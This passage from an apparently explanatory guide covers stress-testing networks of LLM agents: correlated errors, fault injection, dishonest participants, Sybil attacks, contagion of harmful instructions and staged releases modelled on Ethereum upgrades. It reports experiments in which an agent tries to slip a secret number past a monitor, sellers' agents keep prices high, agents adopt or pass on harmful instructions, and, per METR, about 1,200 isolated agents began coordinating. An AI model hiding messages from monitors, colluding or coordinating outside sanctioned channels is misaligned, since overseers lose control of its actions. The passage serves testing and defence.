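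Flint and colleagues found similar effects when they changed the payoffs, the length of the memory and the randomness of the models' answers. In a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, populations still developed biases that grew stronger with size, but the researchers say they need more tests to find out whether reversals occur in this version too.

Testers can't use the thresholds for these word pairs to predict how agents will interpret prices, but the study shows that they can't assume a collective result will stay the same as a network grows. In the tax example, the designer can add a required field that shows whether the price includes tax, so the agents don't have to settle this among themselves.

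### Mistakes that agents share

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another. Their errors are correlated if they make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

Suppose the purchasing network settles disputes by majority vote, and each committee member is wrong about 20% of disputes. If the members err independently, a larger committee soon becomes very reliable. Now suppose instead that 10% of disputes mislead every agent, perhaps because of an ambiguous product description, and that each agent is independently wrong about one in nine of the rest. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but the committee does much worse:

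| Committee members | Wrong rulings, independent mistakes | Wrong rulings, partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 101 | Less than one in a billion | 10.0% |

Adding members can't bring the second error rate below 10%. The committee is also unanimous whenever a dispute misleads every member, so a large majority doesn't guarantee a correct ruling.

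Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

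Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little in common. But models from different companies may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

The reliability of a committee that rules yes or no depends on how often its members are wrong about the same dispute. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the judges always err together. A standard formula converts this into an effective number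 of independent votes, k/(1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events, because surprising outcomes push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

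A majority vote can even be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't be the whole explanation, because 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 99.6% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

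Mixing models improved accuracy on the logic test described earlier, so it can be worthwhile. The gain depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap on the task, and testers can measure that overlap directly.

### Shared weaknesses and social influence

A unanimous wrong answer may come from a shared weakness or from agents persuading one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat these as separate failures. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists six types of failure in groups of agents. In the purchasing network, they might look like this:

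| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent reads "10.5K hinges" as 105,000, and the agents after it order, ship and pay for them |
| Communication failure | A supplier reports an order as "ready", meaning packed, and the buyer takes this to mean dispatched |
| Monoculture collapse | All 2,000 agents on one model misread the same product description |
| Conformity bias | Committee members abandon a correct ruling after reading what the others think |
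| Deficient theory of mind | A supplier doesn't mention a delay because it assumes that the buyer can see its stock record |
| Mixed motives | Each agent reserves spare delivery slots for itself, leaving none for urgent orders |

A tester can separate monoculture collapse from conformity bias by having the committee members rule on each dispute alone, then discuss it and rule again. Mistakes that many members make in the first ruling suggest a shared weakness, and using less similar models may reduce them. Mistakes that appear only after the discussion suggest social influence, which the designer can limit by collecting votes before the members see one another's opinions.

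Reid and colleagues considered only systems in which one organisation controls every agent. A network of 40 firms can have all six failures, as well as others caused by the owners' conflicting interests.

### Failures in groups of two to eleven

Interaction can cause trouble in very small groups. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 15 settings with 2 to 11 agents, including these:

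| Setting | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of identical goods set prices for ten rounds | 3 | Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with a basic prompt, 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns, and 3 of 5 when the prompt also described a patient character |
| Agents divide up a project in which two of the three steps pay badly | 3 | The project remained unfinished in 3 of 3 runs |
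| An agent summarises reports on a false news story, which seven of its ten sources draw from popular outlets | 11 | It judged the story true in 6 of 10 runs |
| Agents plan a medical treatment in sequence, and one recommends the wrong plan | 5 | The group chose the wrong plan in 0 of 10 runs, and in 10 of 10 when the prompts of later agents described that agent as highly experienced |
| An agent tries to pass a secret number to another without a monitor noticing | 3 | It succeeded in 0 of 10 runs |

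The treatment experiment is the clearest evidence, because only the description of the agent's experience changed between the two sets of runs. The news experiment had no comparison runs without a misled majority, so it is unclear how many of the six wrong verdicts the majority caused. Most of the frequencies are also imprecise. Six wrong verdicts in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and chance could easily account for the difference between one and three runs with high prices. The secret-number experiment used only gpt-4o-mini, a small model, so stronger models might succeed where it failed.

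In another experiment, GPT-4o asked users to clarify ambiguous travel requests when it worked alone, but never did so when it served as a planner that passed its work to booking agents. In one case, the planner chose a Springfield without asking which one the user meant. A supplier's model could therefore pass a test with ambiguous orders on its own and still fail in live use if the supplier divides each order among several agents. The tester should send the ambiguous orders through the supplier's whole system.

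Sensible individual choices can also leave everyone worse off. In one test, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing capacity. If their requests totalled more than 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/total)². If all five requested 4 units, each would get 4, but if all five requested 8, each would get only 2. The agents' requests exceeded the server's capacity under all three prompts, including one that made avoiding the overload their main goal. In the purchasing network, a fixed limit on each firm's reservations would be more reliable than a prompt asking its agents to be considerate.

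The experiments by Huang and colleagues show that these failures, like the team failures in the MAST list, can arise from interaction in small groups. Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of agents while keeping everything else the same, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the failures become more common as groups grow.

Some collective behaviours could become less common as the number of agents grows. In the pricing experiment, each unit cost the seller 10, and the seller with the lowest price won the sale or split it with others at the same price. If three sellers all charge 15, each earns an average of 1.67 a round, and one that cuts its price to 14 earns 4, or 2.4 times as much. With 20 sellers, each earns 0.25, and one that cuts its price to 14 earns 16 times as much. High prices should be harder to maintain among 20 sellers, unless sellers that run on the same model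 also respond to one another's prices in the same way. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a test with more sellers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents began coordinating in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. Testers who treat simultaneous runs as independent should therefore confirm that agents in different runs had no contact.

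### Testing at several sizes

A tester looking for effects of size in the purchasing network first chooses an outcome to measure, such as the share of quotations that include tax or the gap between winning bids and suppliers' costs. The tester then measures it in populations of 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 agents, keeping the models, prompts and starting memories the same.

A buyer that contacts 20 suppliers reaches a far larger share of a small network than of the full one. The tester can therefore have each buyer contact only two suppliers at every size, then repeat the larger runs with 20 to see whether the number of contacts matters.

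Stored probabilities make the largest populations affordable to test when agents have few options. If each of the 1,365 memories takes a 1,000-token prompt, building a table costs about $1.40 per model at the price assumed earlier, or $7 for all five families. Running the models directly would take two calls per game, so a population of 10,000 that needed 15 rounds to agree would make 300,000 calls and cost about $300 per run. But the tables grow quickly as agents get more options. A choice among three words would require 66,430 memories, and a choice among ten would require more than 10 billion. For richer choices, the tester has to run full agents in smaller populations and simplified agents in larger ones, after checking that both give the same results at sizes where running both is affordable.

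A hundred runs at each size give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. If the result changes by more than that between 100 and 300 agents, the tester should test sizes in between to find the threshold. A result that stays the same from 3,000 to 10,000 agents is good evidence of how a network of about that size will behave, but the Qwen example shows why stable results from 30 to 100 agents are not enough.

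The tester should also examine each run separately. If half of the quotations across all runs include tax, every run may be evenly split, or half of the runs may have settled on one reading and half on the other. If every run is split, buyers and suppliers within one network will keep misunderstanding each other. If each run has settled on one reading, they will understand each other, but nobody can predict which reading the live network will adopt.

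Mixed populations need their own tests because testers can't simply average the results from uniform ones. If half the agents ran on Qwen and half on Llama, one half would tend towards "her" and the other towards "his", and the whole population might settle on either word or neither. The tester can begin with a uniform population for each of the five families, then give each simulated agent the table for its own model and run the planned mix. The two-minute claim allows up to 30% of agents to use the same family, so the tests should include mixes at that limit as well as equal shares. They should also vary the order in which the families join, since later members may adopt a convention set by earlier ones.

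A tester can check for shared mistakes with a small population by giving the same 1,000 orders to one agent from each of the five families and comparing their readings with the agreed ones. If each family misread 10% of the orders independently, all five would misread the same order about once in 100,000 orders. If all five misread even one of the 1,000, that would therefore be strong evidence of a shared weakness, and the designer could see from the order's wording what to clarify in the protocol.

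## Injecting faults and dishonest participants

Ordinary traffic may go for months without a buyer's agent crashing between two messages or a firm lying to its partners. Testers can cause such faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, and check whether the protocol's claims still hold. For the purchasing network, six kinds of fault run roughly from the easiest to handle to the hardest:

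| Fault | What to inject | What to measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed agents | Kill 5% of agents at random moments and restart them ten minutes later | Double confirmations, unfinished jobs, late jobs | No double confirmations, every job ends, 99% end within two minutes |
| Lost, delayed or repeated messages | Drop, hold back or repeat 1% of each type of message | The same, plus messages per job | No double confirmations, every job ends, no job takes more than 70 messages |
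| Split network | Cut 20 firms off from the other 20 for ten minutes | Decisions on each side, time to recover | No conflicting decisions, every job ends after reconnection |
| Stale directory entries | Put departed agents or old addresses in 10% of registry entries | Announcements that reach nobody, late jobs | No order goes to the wrong firm, and 99% of jobs still end within two minutes |
| Confident wrong answers | Change the quantity, unit or price in valid quotations | Share of errors that buyers catch before confirming | No wrong order confirmed in 300 attempts, which rules out a rate above 1% |
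| Lying participants | Have 13 of the 40 firms tell different firms different things | Whether honest firms reach the same decision | No conflicting decisions, every vote ends |

The timing of a crash can matter more than the number of crashes. If a buyer's software crashes after sending a confirmation but before recording it, the software may confirm the job to a second supplier when it restarts. Killing agents on a timer, as ProtocolBench does, will rarely crash an agent in that short interval, so testers should also crash the buyer's software after each step of awarding a job.

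Some lost messages do more harm than others. Losing one of 20 bids still leaves the buyer with 19, but losing the award, acceptance or confirmation stalls the job. If 1% of messages disappear and nobody resends them, about 3% of jobs stall. Resending each lost message once cuts this to 0.03% if losses are independent. But resending also creates duplicates, so a supplier that receives the same confirmation twice must ship only once.

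If a network of 40 firms splits in half, neither side should be able to expel a supplier, because tolerating 13 dishonest firms requires 27 matching votes and each side has only 20. Testers should also try a split of 30 and 10, where the larger side can continue, and a one-way fault in which a firm can send messages but not receive them.

Delays can grow as they pass through a system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injected a single one-second delay into each run of two programming systems. Delaying a message between agents slowed the simpler system by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, which has more phases and messages, the average slowdown was 59 seconds but the median was only 6.6 seconds, because a few very slow runs raised the average. Some of the slowdown may be chance, since runs with language models vary in length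 even without faults. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar tests and the expected response to each. If an agent crashes, for example, an orchestrator should give its task to another agent. The purchasing network has no orchestrator, so each buyer's software has to detect the crash and find another supplier.

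### Wrong messages that look right

A message with missing content may not cause the visible problem that a missing message usually does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected both kinds of fault into teams of agents that worked on 100 web, office and programming tasks. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80% failed. Some of these runs reached the right answer but counted as failures because the required evidence was missing, so fewer than 80% gave wrong answers.

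At most about 2% of failures caused by messages that never arrived gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76% of those caused by messages missing part of their content. A tester who counts only errors and time-outs would therefore overlook most failures from incomplete messages.

Teams that sent the evidence to the final decision-maker by two routes succeeded in 53% of runs with a fault, compared with about 3% for teams with one route. Most of the faults affected only one of the two routes. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route, all the runs failed. In the purchasing network, a second copy of a wrong quotation would not help, but a buyer could compare the quotation with the supplier's published prices.

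Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults, but did little for faulty content. Checking the evidence and fetching it again raised success from 56% to 100% when content was missing. The two protections fixed entirely different failures, so testers need to check both.

Engineers must also be able to trace a fault from the logs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, with 275 runs covering five systems, ten kinds of fault and a fault-free control.

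### Breaking live systems on purpose

Some companies inject faults into systems that are serving customers, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix popularised it by shutting down its servers at random during working hours. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of jobs that end within two minutes, and predict that it will not change. They then inject one fault into a small part of the system and compare that part with an unaffected one. The test stops automatically if service falls below a set limit.

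A firm in the purchasing network could shut down 5 of its 250 agents for an hour without asking anyone. It couldn't disconnect another firm's agents, and corrupting a live quotation could lead to a real order for the wrong goods. Those faults belong in a test network, or in live jobs that every firm involved has agreed to treat as tests.

### Replaying a rare sequence

Suppose a double order occurs only if an acceptance arrives late, then the buyer restarts, and then another bid arrives. Rerunning the test will usually produce different timing and no failure.

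A simulator can make a sequence of events repeatable by running every agent inside one program with an artificial clock. The program decides which message to deliver next, how long to delay it and which agent to crash. One random seed determines all these choices, so the same seed produces the same events. Testers can run millions of jobs with different seeds, save any seed whose run violates a claim about the protocol, and replay it while they look for the cause. They should also save the sequence of events, because a repair can change the order in which the program uses its random numbers, and the same seed may then produce different events.

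Because a language model's answers vary, the simulator has to store each one and return it during the replay. If a repair changes the prompt, the stored answer no longer applies and the model has to answer again.

Seeds can also make comparisons fairer. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) used seeds to determine which tool calls failed, with the same seeds for every method it compared. But each fault also depended on the method's name, so two methods could face different faults on the same task. Leaving out the name would have matched the faults more closely.

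Choosing faults at random is a slow way to find failures that need several faults at once. One job in the purchasing network involves 43 messages, which gives 12,341 ways to lose three. Lineage-driven fault injection, a technique Zhou and colleagues mention, targets the events that a successful result depended on. A confirmed order depended on five messages: the winning supplier's announcement and bid, the award, the acceptance and the confirmation. Each of these can be lost or delivered, which gives only 32 combinations, so a tester can try them all.

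### Reaching agreement with dishonest members

A group of at least 3f+1 participants can tolerate f liars if it follows a suitable method. Recent experiments tested how well language-model agents cope with liars when they discuss a question or follow a simple prompt.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* asked agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed a factual question while one or three of them kept asserting a false answer.

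| Experiment | Group size | Bad agents | Number the bound allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4 to 16 | None | Not applicable | Valid agreement in 42% of runs |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 9 to 12 | 1 to 4 (11% to 33%) | 2 or 3 | Less agreement, mostly because runs timed out |
| *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* | 17 | 2 (12%) | 5 | Agreement in 10% to 70% of runs, or 100% with a filter |
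| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 6 (86%) | 2 | Group right on 70% to 90% of arithmetic questions |
| Lee and colleagues | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 | Honest majority right on 10% or 93% of problems, depending on the method |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 1 (10%) | 3 | 44.8% of honest agents ended with the false answer |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 | 60.5% of honest agents ended with the false answer |

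The bound predicted these results poorly, since groups failed within it and succeeded beyond it. Berdoz and colleagues' agents often failed to agree even without liars, and their success rate fell from 47% in groups of four to 33% in groups of 16. Wrong agreements were rare, so the main problem was liveness. The stopping rule made agreement harder to reach, because two-thirds of all agents had to vote to stop. If four liars in a group of 12 refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

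The filter that brought agreement to 100% was ordinary code that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before they reached the model. It worked even when it discarded six proposals from each end and there were only two liars. However, these liars pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. It might not have removed plausible numbers proposed by liars.

In the test that succeeded with six bad agents out of seven, the bad agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, so the result isn't evidence that a group can tolerate six liars. On the arithmetic questions, the seven agents averaged at least 63% accuracy before any discussion, so the weaker models must have given more right answers than wrong ones.

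Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this on competition mathematics problems, with liars that always reported complete confidence. The honest agents, which ran on GPT-5.6-sol and were in the majority, had solved every problem before the discussion but were right on only 10% after it. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself and discarded the worst, the honest agents were right on 93%, still slightly worse than before the discussion. This method worked with more liars than the bound allows because the agents could check the mathematics. A buyer can't check a supplier's claim about its stock in the same way.

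In the experiment with false answers, Huang and colleagues also asked each honest agent for its answer in private. With three liars, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Testers should therefore question agents separately, because a log of the discussion can understate how often honest agents accept the false answer.

The influence of dishonest agents may also grow gradually, without a sharp threshold. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied 12 agents that decided whether to dismiss a borderline security alert and gained by matching their partners. They predicted, using only logs from honest groups, that with two, four and five agents committed to dismissal, the others would dismiss the alert 60%, 65% and 68% of the time. The measured rates were 61%, 66% and 68%. The test used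 one small model, but a similar forecast could help testers choose which attacks to run at full scale.

The position of dishonest agents matters as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on a word, then made some of them always use another. In the network where numbers of contacts were most unequal, overturning the agreement typically took 3% of agents if they were the best connected, 16% if they were chosen at random, and 35% if they were the least connected. In the purchasing network, 3% is 300 agents, only slightly more than one firm owns. Tests that place dishonest agents at random could therefore greatly overstate the network's resistance.

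Groups that tolerate the same number of dishonest members can still differ in reliability. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) calculated the reliability of PBFT, a classical agreement protocol, assuming each member has a 1% chance of failing. Groups of four and five both tolerate one, but the group of five was 42 to 60 times safer and slightly more likely to stall. These figures would not apply to agents that fail together because they share a model.

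### Fake identities and the cost of joining

The 3f+1 bound requires a reliable count of separate participants. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that an open network without a trusted authority can't produce such a count except under unrealistic conditions. Creating many false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack.

Members of a network can observe a remote participant only through its messages. To check that two identities are separate, they can ask each to do something resource-intensive, such as a long computation. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. Members also have to test all identities at the same time, or the attacker can use one computer to pass the tests in turn. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers fails if enough of those members are fake.

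Checking that a different human stands behind each account doesn't help much either, because one person can run many agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that copying an agent costs almost nothing. An open network therefore needs an authority that vouches for members or a cost of joining. The usual defences make different assumptions:

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
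| Identity registry | An authority links each agent to a verified owner | The authority is careful and honest, and owners can't cheaply create new companies |
| Deposit | Each identity locks up money and loses it for misconduct | Others can prove the misconduct, and the deposit is larger than the gain |
| Reputation | Buyers consult ratings from earlier trades | The raters are separate parties, and past conduct predicts future conduct |

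A registry that accepts anyone offers little protection against dishonest participants. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries, has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders, and that manipulation of ratings through false identities was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. According to *AgentValve* (2026), submitting a rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain, so a thousand false ratings would cost about $55 on Ethereum or $4 on BNB Chain.

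One remedy is to group raters that share a source of funds and limit each group's influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner's agents don't look like a hundred opinions. This suits the purchasing network, where 40 known firms own all the agents, but it gives whoever verifies the owners power over who can join.

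If each identity in the purchasing network required a $100 deposit, an attacker would have to lock up $500,000 to create 5,000 false ones. But an honest firm with 250 agents would also have to lock up $25,000, and the deposit would not deter an agent that could gain $30,000 from one fraudulent order. Deposits can also fail when the same money backs several services. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proves that an attacker can sometimes do better by splitting its stake among several identities, because a single stake large enough to attack a well-protected service is larger than necessary to attack a weaker one.

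A good reputation doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. *AgentValve* limits the credit that honest participants extend to others, and a dishonest group can't get more credit from them in total by creating more identities.

A tester can check these defences by giving one firm 1,000 extra identities in a test network. If buyers are equally likely to choose any identity as a candidate, the firm's average number of places among a buyer's 20 rises from 0.5 to 2.3. The network passes if the extra identities bring the firm no more places, votes or influence over ratings.

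### Harmful instructions that spread

A compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to other agents, which may act on them and pass them on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1, but if R is above 1 it can keep growing until few unaffected agents remain. In the simplest model, R is the number of agents that each affected agent contacts, multiplied by the chance that a contacted agent adopts the instruction.

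If an affected agent in the purchasing network contacts 20 others and 4% adopt the instruction, R is 0.8, and one initial case leads to about five in total. If 6% adopt it, R is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow. At the same 6% rate, a trial with only ten contacts per agent would have an R of 0.6 and would not reveal this risk.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) measured how the number of contacts affects the spread of a false claim in groups of six agents. A third of the agents that received the claim adopted it. With two, four and five contacts, the first agent affected an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, so the threshold, where the average reaches one, is three contacts. Six agents are too few to show sustained growth. In simulations of 32 agents, the risk of a large outbreak rose gradually with the reproduction number, R. At least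 seven agents were affected in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.2. A network can therefore have an occasional large outbreak even when R is below 1.

In Niu and colleagues' model, having more contacts doesn't raise R if each agent divides a fixed message allowance among them, because each contact then receives proportionally fewer messages. Limiting each agent's outgoing messages is therefore one possible defence.

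An agent that behaves well on normal tasks may still follow harmful instructions. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tests where agents inherited another agent's unsafe work. They tested one handover at a time, so these results don't show how far the behaviour would spread.

A few agents can also do most of the spreading, which an average doesn't show. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of agents affected earlier in the runs affected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of further cases. Screening what the most widely read agents share could therefore prevent much of the spread.

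Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a defence that checks claims against outside evidence, gives unreliable agents less weight and isolates some of them. It reduced R for false claims from 1.08 to 0.81. In networks where a few agents had many of the connections, R fell from 1.21 to 0.92. The tests used groups of only six agents and ran for only five rounds. A defence against false claims may also work less well against harmful instructions.

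Testers can safely measure how instructions spread between agents by using a harmless one, such as adding a meaningless word to the next message, in an isolated test network. They should first confirm the isolation, because Wu and colleagues found that supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a default network setting. They should test each model family separately, at the highest number of contacts the protocol allows. The network passes if the whole confidence interval for R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent spreads the instruction, is below 1 and no run exceeds a size limit set beforehand.

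## Releasing in stages and learning from live use

An isolated test network contains only the faults that testers thought to inject. Live use adds strangers, real money and unfamiliar software. Firms therefore release a protocol in stages, adding a few of these conditions at a time and limiting the damage a mistake can do.

### Five stages

For the purchasing network, the stages might look like this, with limits chosen for illustration:

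| Stage | New condition | What it can reveal | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial | Three firms' real agents trade with made-up orders | Misread messages, wrong settings, missing permissions | A double confirmation, or a made-up order that reaches a real warehouse |
| Shadow run | The new software receives copies of real announcements, and nobody acts on its replies | Requests that no tester imagined, real daily peaks | A shadow reply that reaches a real buyer, or a slowdown in the live system |
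| Public test network | Anyone may join and trade with play money | Unfamiliar software, false identities, attacks by outsiders | Honest firms reach conflicting decisions |
| Capped release | Real orders of up to $500 each, for 2% of jobs | Cheating for profit, disputes over deliveries, how staff react to mistakes | A double confirmation, or total losses above $10,000 |
| Wider release | 1,000 agents, then 3,000, then 10,000 | Overload and collective behaviour that depend on size | Any claim that fails at the new size |

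A shadow run can compare how the old and new software choose among the same 20 bids, but it can't show what would have happened next. If the new software asks supplier B a question that the old software never asked, the copied traffic contains no answer. Shadow agents also need read-only access to stock systems, or they may reserve real goods. Copying every job would cost another $400 an hour in model calls at the price assumed earlier, so a firm might copy a tenth of them for $40 an hour.

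Play money limits what a public test network can reveal about fraud, because suppliers gain nothing by cheating. Paying outsiders for each fault they report gives them a reason to look.

In a capped release, participants face real incentives, but the network handles few jobs. At 2% of normal traffic, the purchasing network would handle 200 jobs an hour, or 144,000 in 30 days. If none led to a double order, that would rule out rates above about one in 48,000, with 95% confidence. The full network handles 240,000 jobs a day, so it could still have about five double orders a day. The low load also hides congestion, although firms can match the full network's rate by holding an hour's capped jobs and sending them all within 72 seconds.

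Limits on delay should allow for random variation. If 1% of jobs are late and delays are independent, the capped release will average 48 late jobs a day. A day with 55 would be unremarkable, but 75 would be a good reason to halt the release.

Each stage tests particular versions of the software. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) advises users of its agent platform to fix the version, test it, approve its promotion and then watch the results. A firm can do this for its own agents, but the other 39 firms may change theirs the day after a test. Firms should record which versions and models took part in each stage, and repeat a short set of tests when a partner announces a change.

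### Ethereum's rehearsals

Ethereum is the most complete precedent for releasing a decentralised protocol in stages, because nobody owns it and several teams write its software independently. It keeps a shared ledger of transactions. Participants called validators lock up deposits and vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final, meaning it can't be reversed, once validators with two-thirds of the deposits support it. Voting runs in epochs of 6.4 minutes. Each validator relies on two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles votes.

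In September 2022 Ethereum switched from energy-intensive mining to validators for agreeing on blocks, a change known as the Merge. Developers first tried the new software on dedicated test networks. From April 2022 they also ran shadow forks, in which a few of their own machines copied the live ledger, switched to the new rules and kept processing users' real transactions, while the live network stayed on the old rules. A shadow fork has the live network's data and traffic, which small test networks lack, but its operators are experts who know what to expect. Three long-running public test networks made the switch between June and August, with outside operators taking part. The live network followed on 15 September without losing finality.

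Ethereum lost finality twice in May 2023, eight months after the Merge. EthStaker's *Finality issue May 2023* (2023) records losses of three epochs (about 19 minutes) on 11 May and eight epochs (about 51 minutes) the next day. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, traces the trouble to consensus clients, including Prysm and Teku, that struggled with valid but old votes. Users could still make transactions and mostly noticed nothing, although the second incident brought the lowest participation of any epoch until then, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*. The Merge rehearsals had tested a planned change on a known date, but this failure began with no upgrade under way, when machines that had fallen behind voted on an outdated view of the ledger.

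Blockworks' *Ethereum Finality Hiccup a ‘Fire Drill’ That ‘Could Have Been Avoided’* quotes operators who believed the loss of finality was preventable. One usual safeguard is to keep each client's share of the deposits below a third, so that if one client fails, the rest can still reach the two-thirds needed for finality. But two clients with a fifth of the deposits each can still stop finality if the same message overwhelms both. The purchasing network's 30% limit on each model family has the same weakness.

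### What the 2025 test networks caught and missed

Ethereum's Pectra upgrade reached Holesky, a large public test network, on 24 February 2025. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block because the address for validators' deposits was misconfigured, and the network split in two.

Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five execution-client teams had set the address wrongly in their Holesky releases. The address differs between each test network and the live one, so the mistake was specific to the test network. It still showed that separate teams can make the same omission, and that if most clients share the error, they can outvote the clients that are right.

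Holesky also tested recovery, which was much harder than diagnosis. Developers found the cause within an hour, but the network regained finality only on 10 March, two weeks later, as Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade Attains Finality on Holesky Testnet Overcoming Disruption* (2025) reports. By then so many validators had asked to leave that the exit queue was a year long. Ethereum Foundation (2025) explains that developers could no longer use Holesky to test Pectra's features for departing validators, so they launched a new test network, Hoodi. A release plan therefore needs a spare test network in case a serious failure leaves the first one unusable.

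A second test network, Sepolia, failed on 5 March. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) reports that many clients stopped including transactions in blocks because of a deposit contract that only Sepolia used. The problem could not have occurred on the live network. Two failures in a row involving test-only settings suggest that testers should keep a test network's settings as close as possible to the live ones and separately check any that must differ.

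On 27 February, while developers were busy with Holesky, an outsider in a bug-hunting competition reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for the same cryptographic calculation. According to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), the report included three test cases, of which Nethermind passed all and Geth only the first. Clients that disagree on a calculation can split the ledger. Ordinary traffic on a test network may never contain the unusual inputs that expose such a fault, so a public test network can't replace a deliberate search.

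Pectra went live in May 2025. Old votes caused trouble again after the next upgrade, Fusaka. On 4 December 2025, they exhausted the resources of nearly all machines running Prysm. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports 248 missed blocks out of 1,344 over 42 epochs (about four and a half hours), and about 382 ether in lost rewards. According to ChainCatcher's summary of Prysm's report, the faulty code had been on a test network for a month, but the conditions that trigger the fault never arose there.

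Every earlier stage had missed the fault, but the damage was limited because other clients kept working. Participation fell from about 97% to 77%, and EtherWorld's *Post-Fusaka Ethereum* notes that this drop is close to Prysm's share of validators. Prysm's own figure for the lowest point is 75%, still above the two-thirds needed for finality. *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that operators could recover by restarting with a setting that switched off the new behaviour, so they didn't have to wait for new software.

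### Stopping a network that nobody owns

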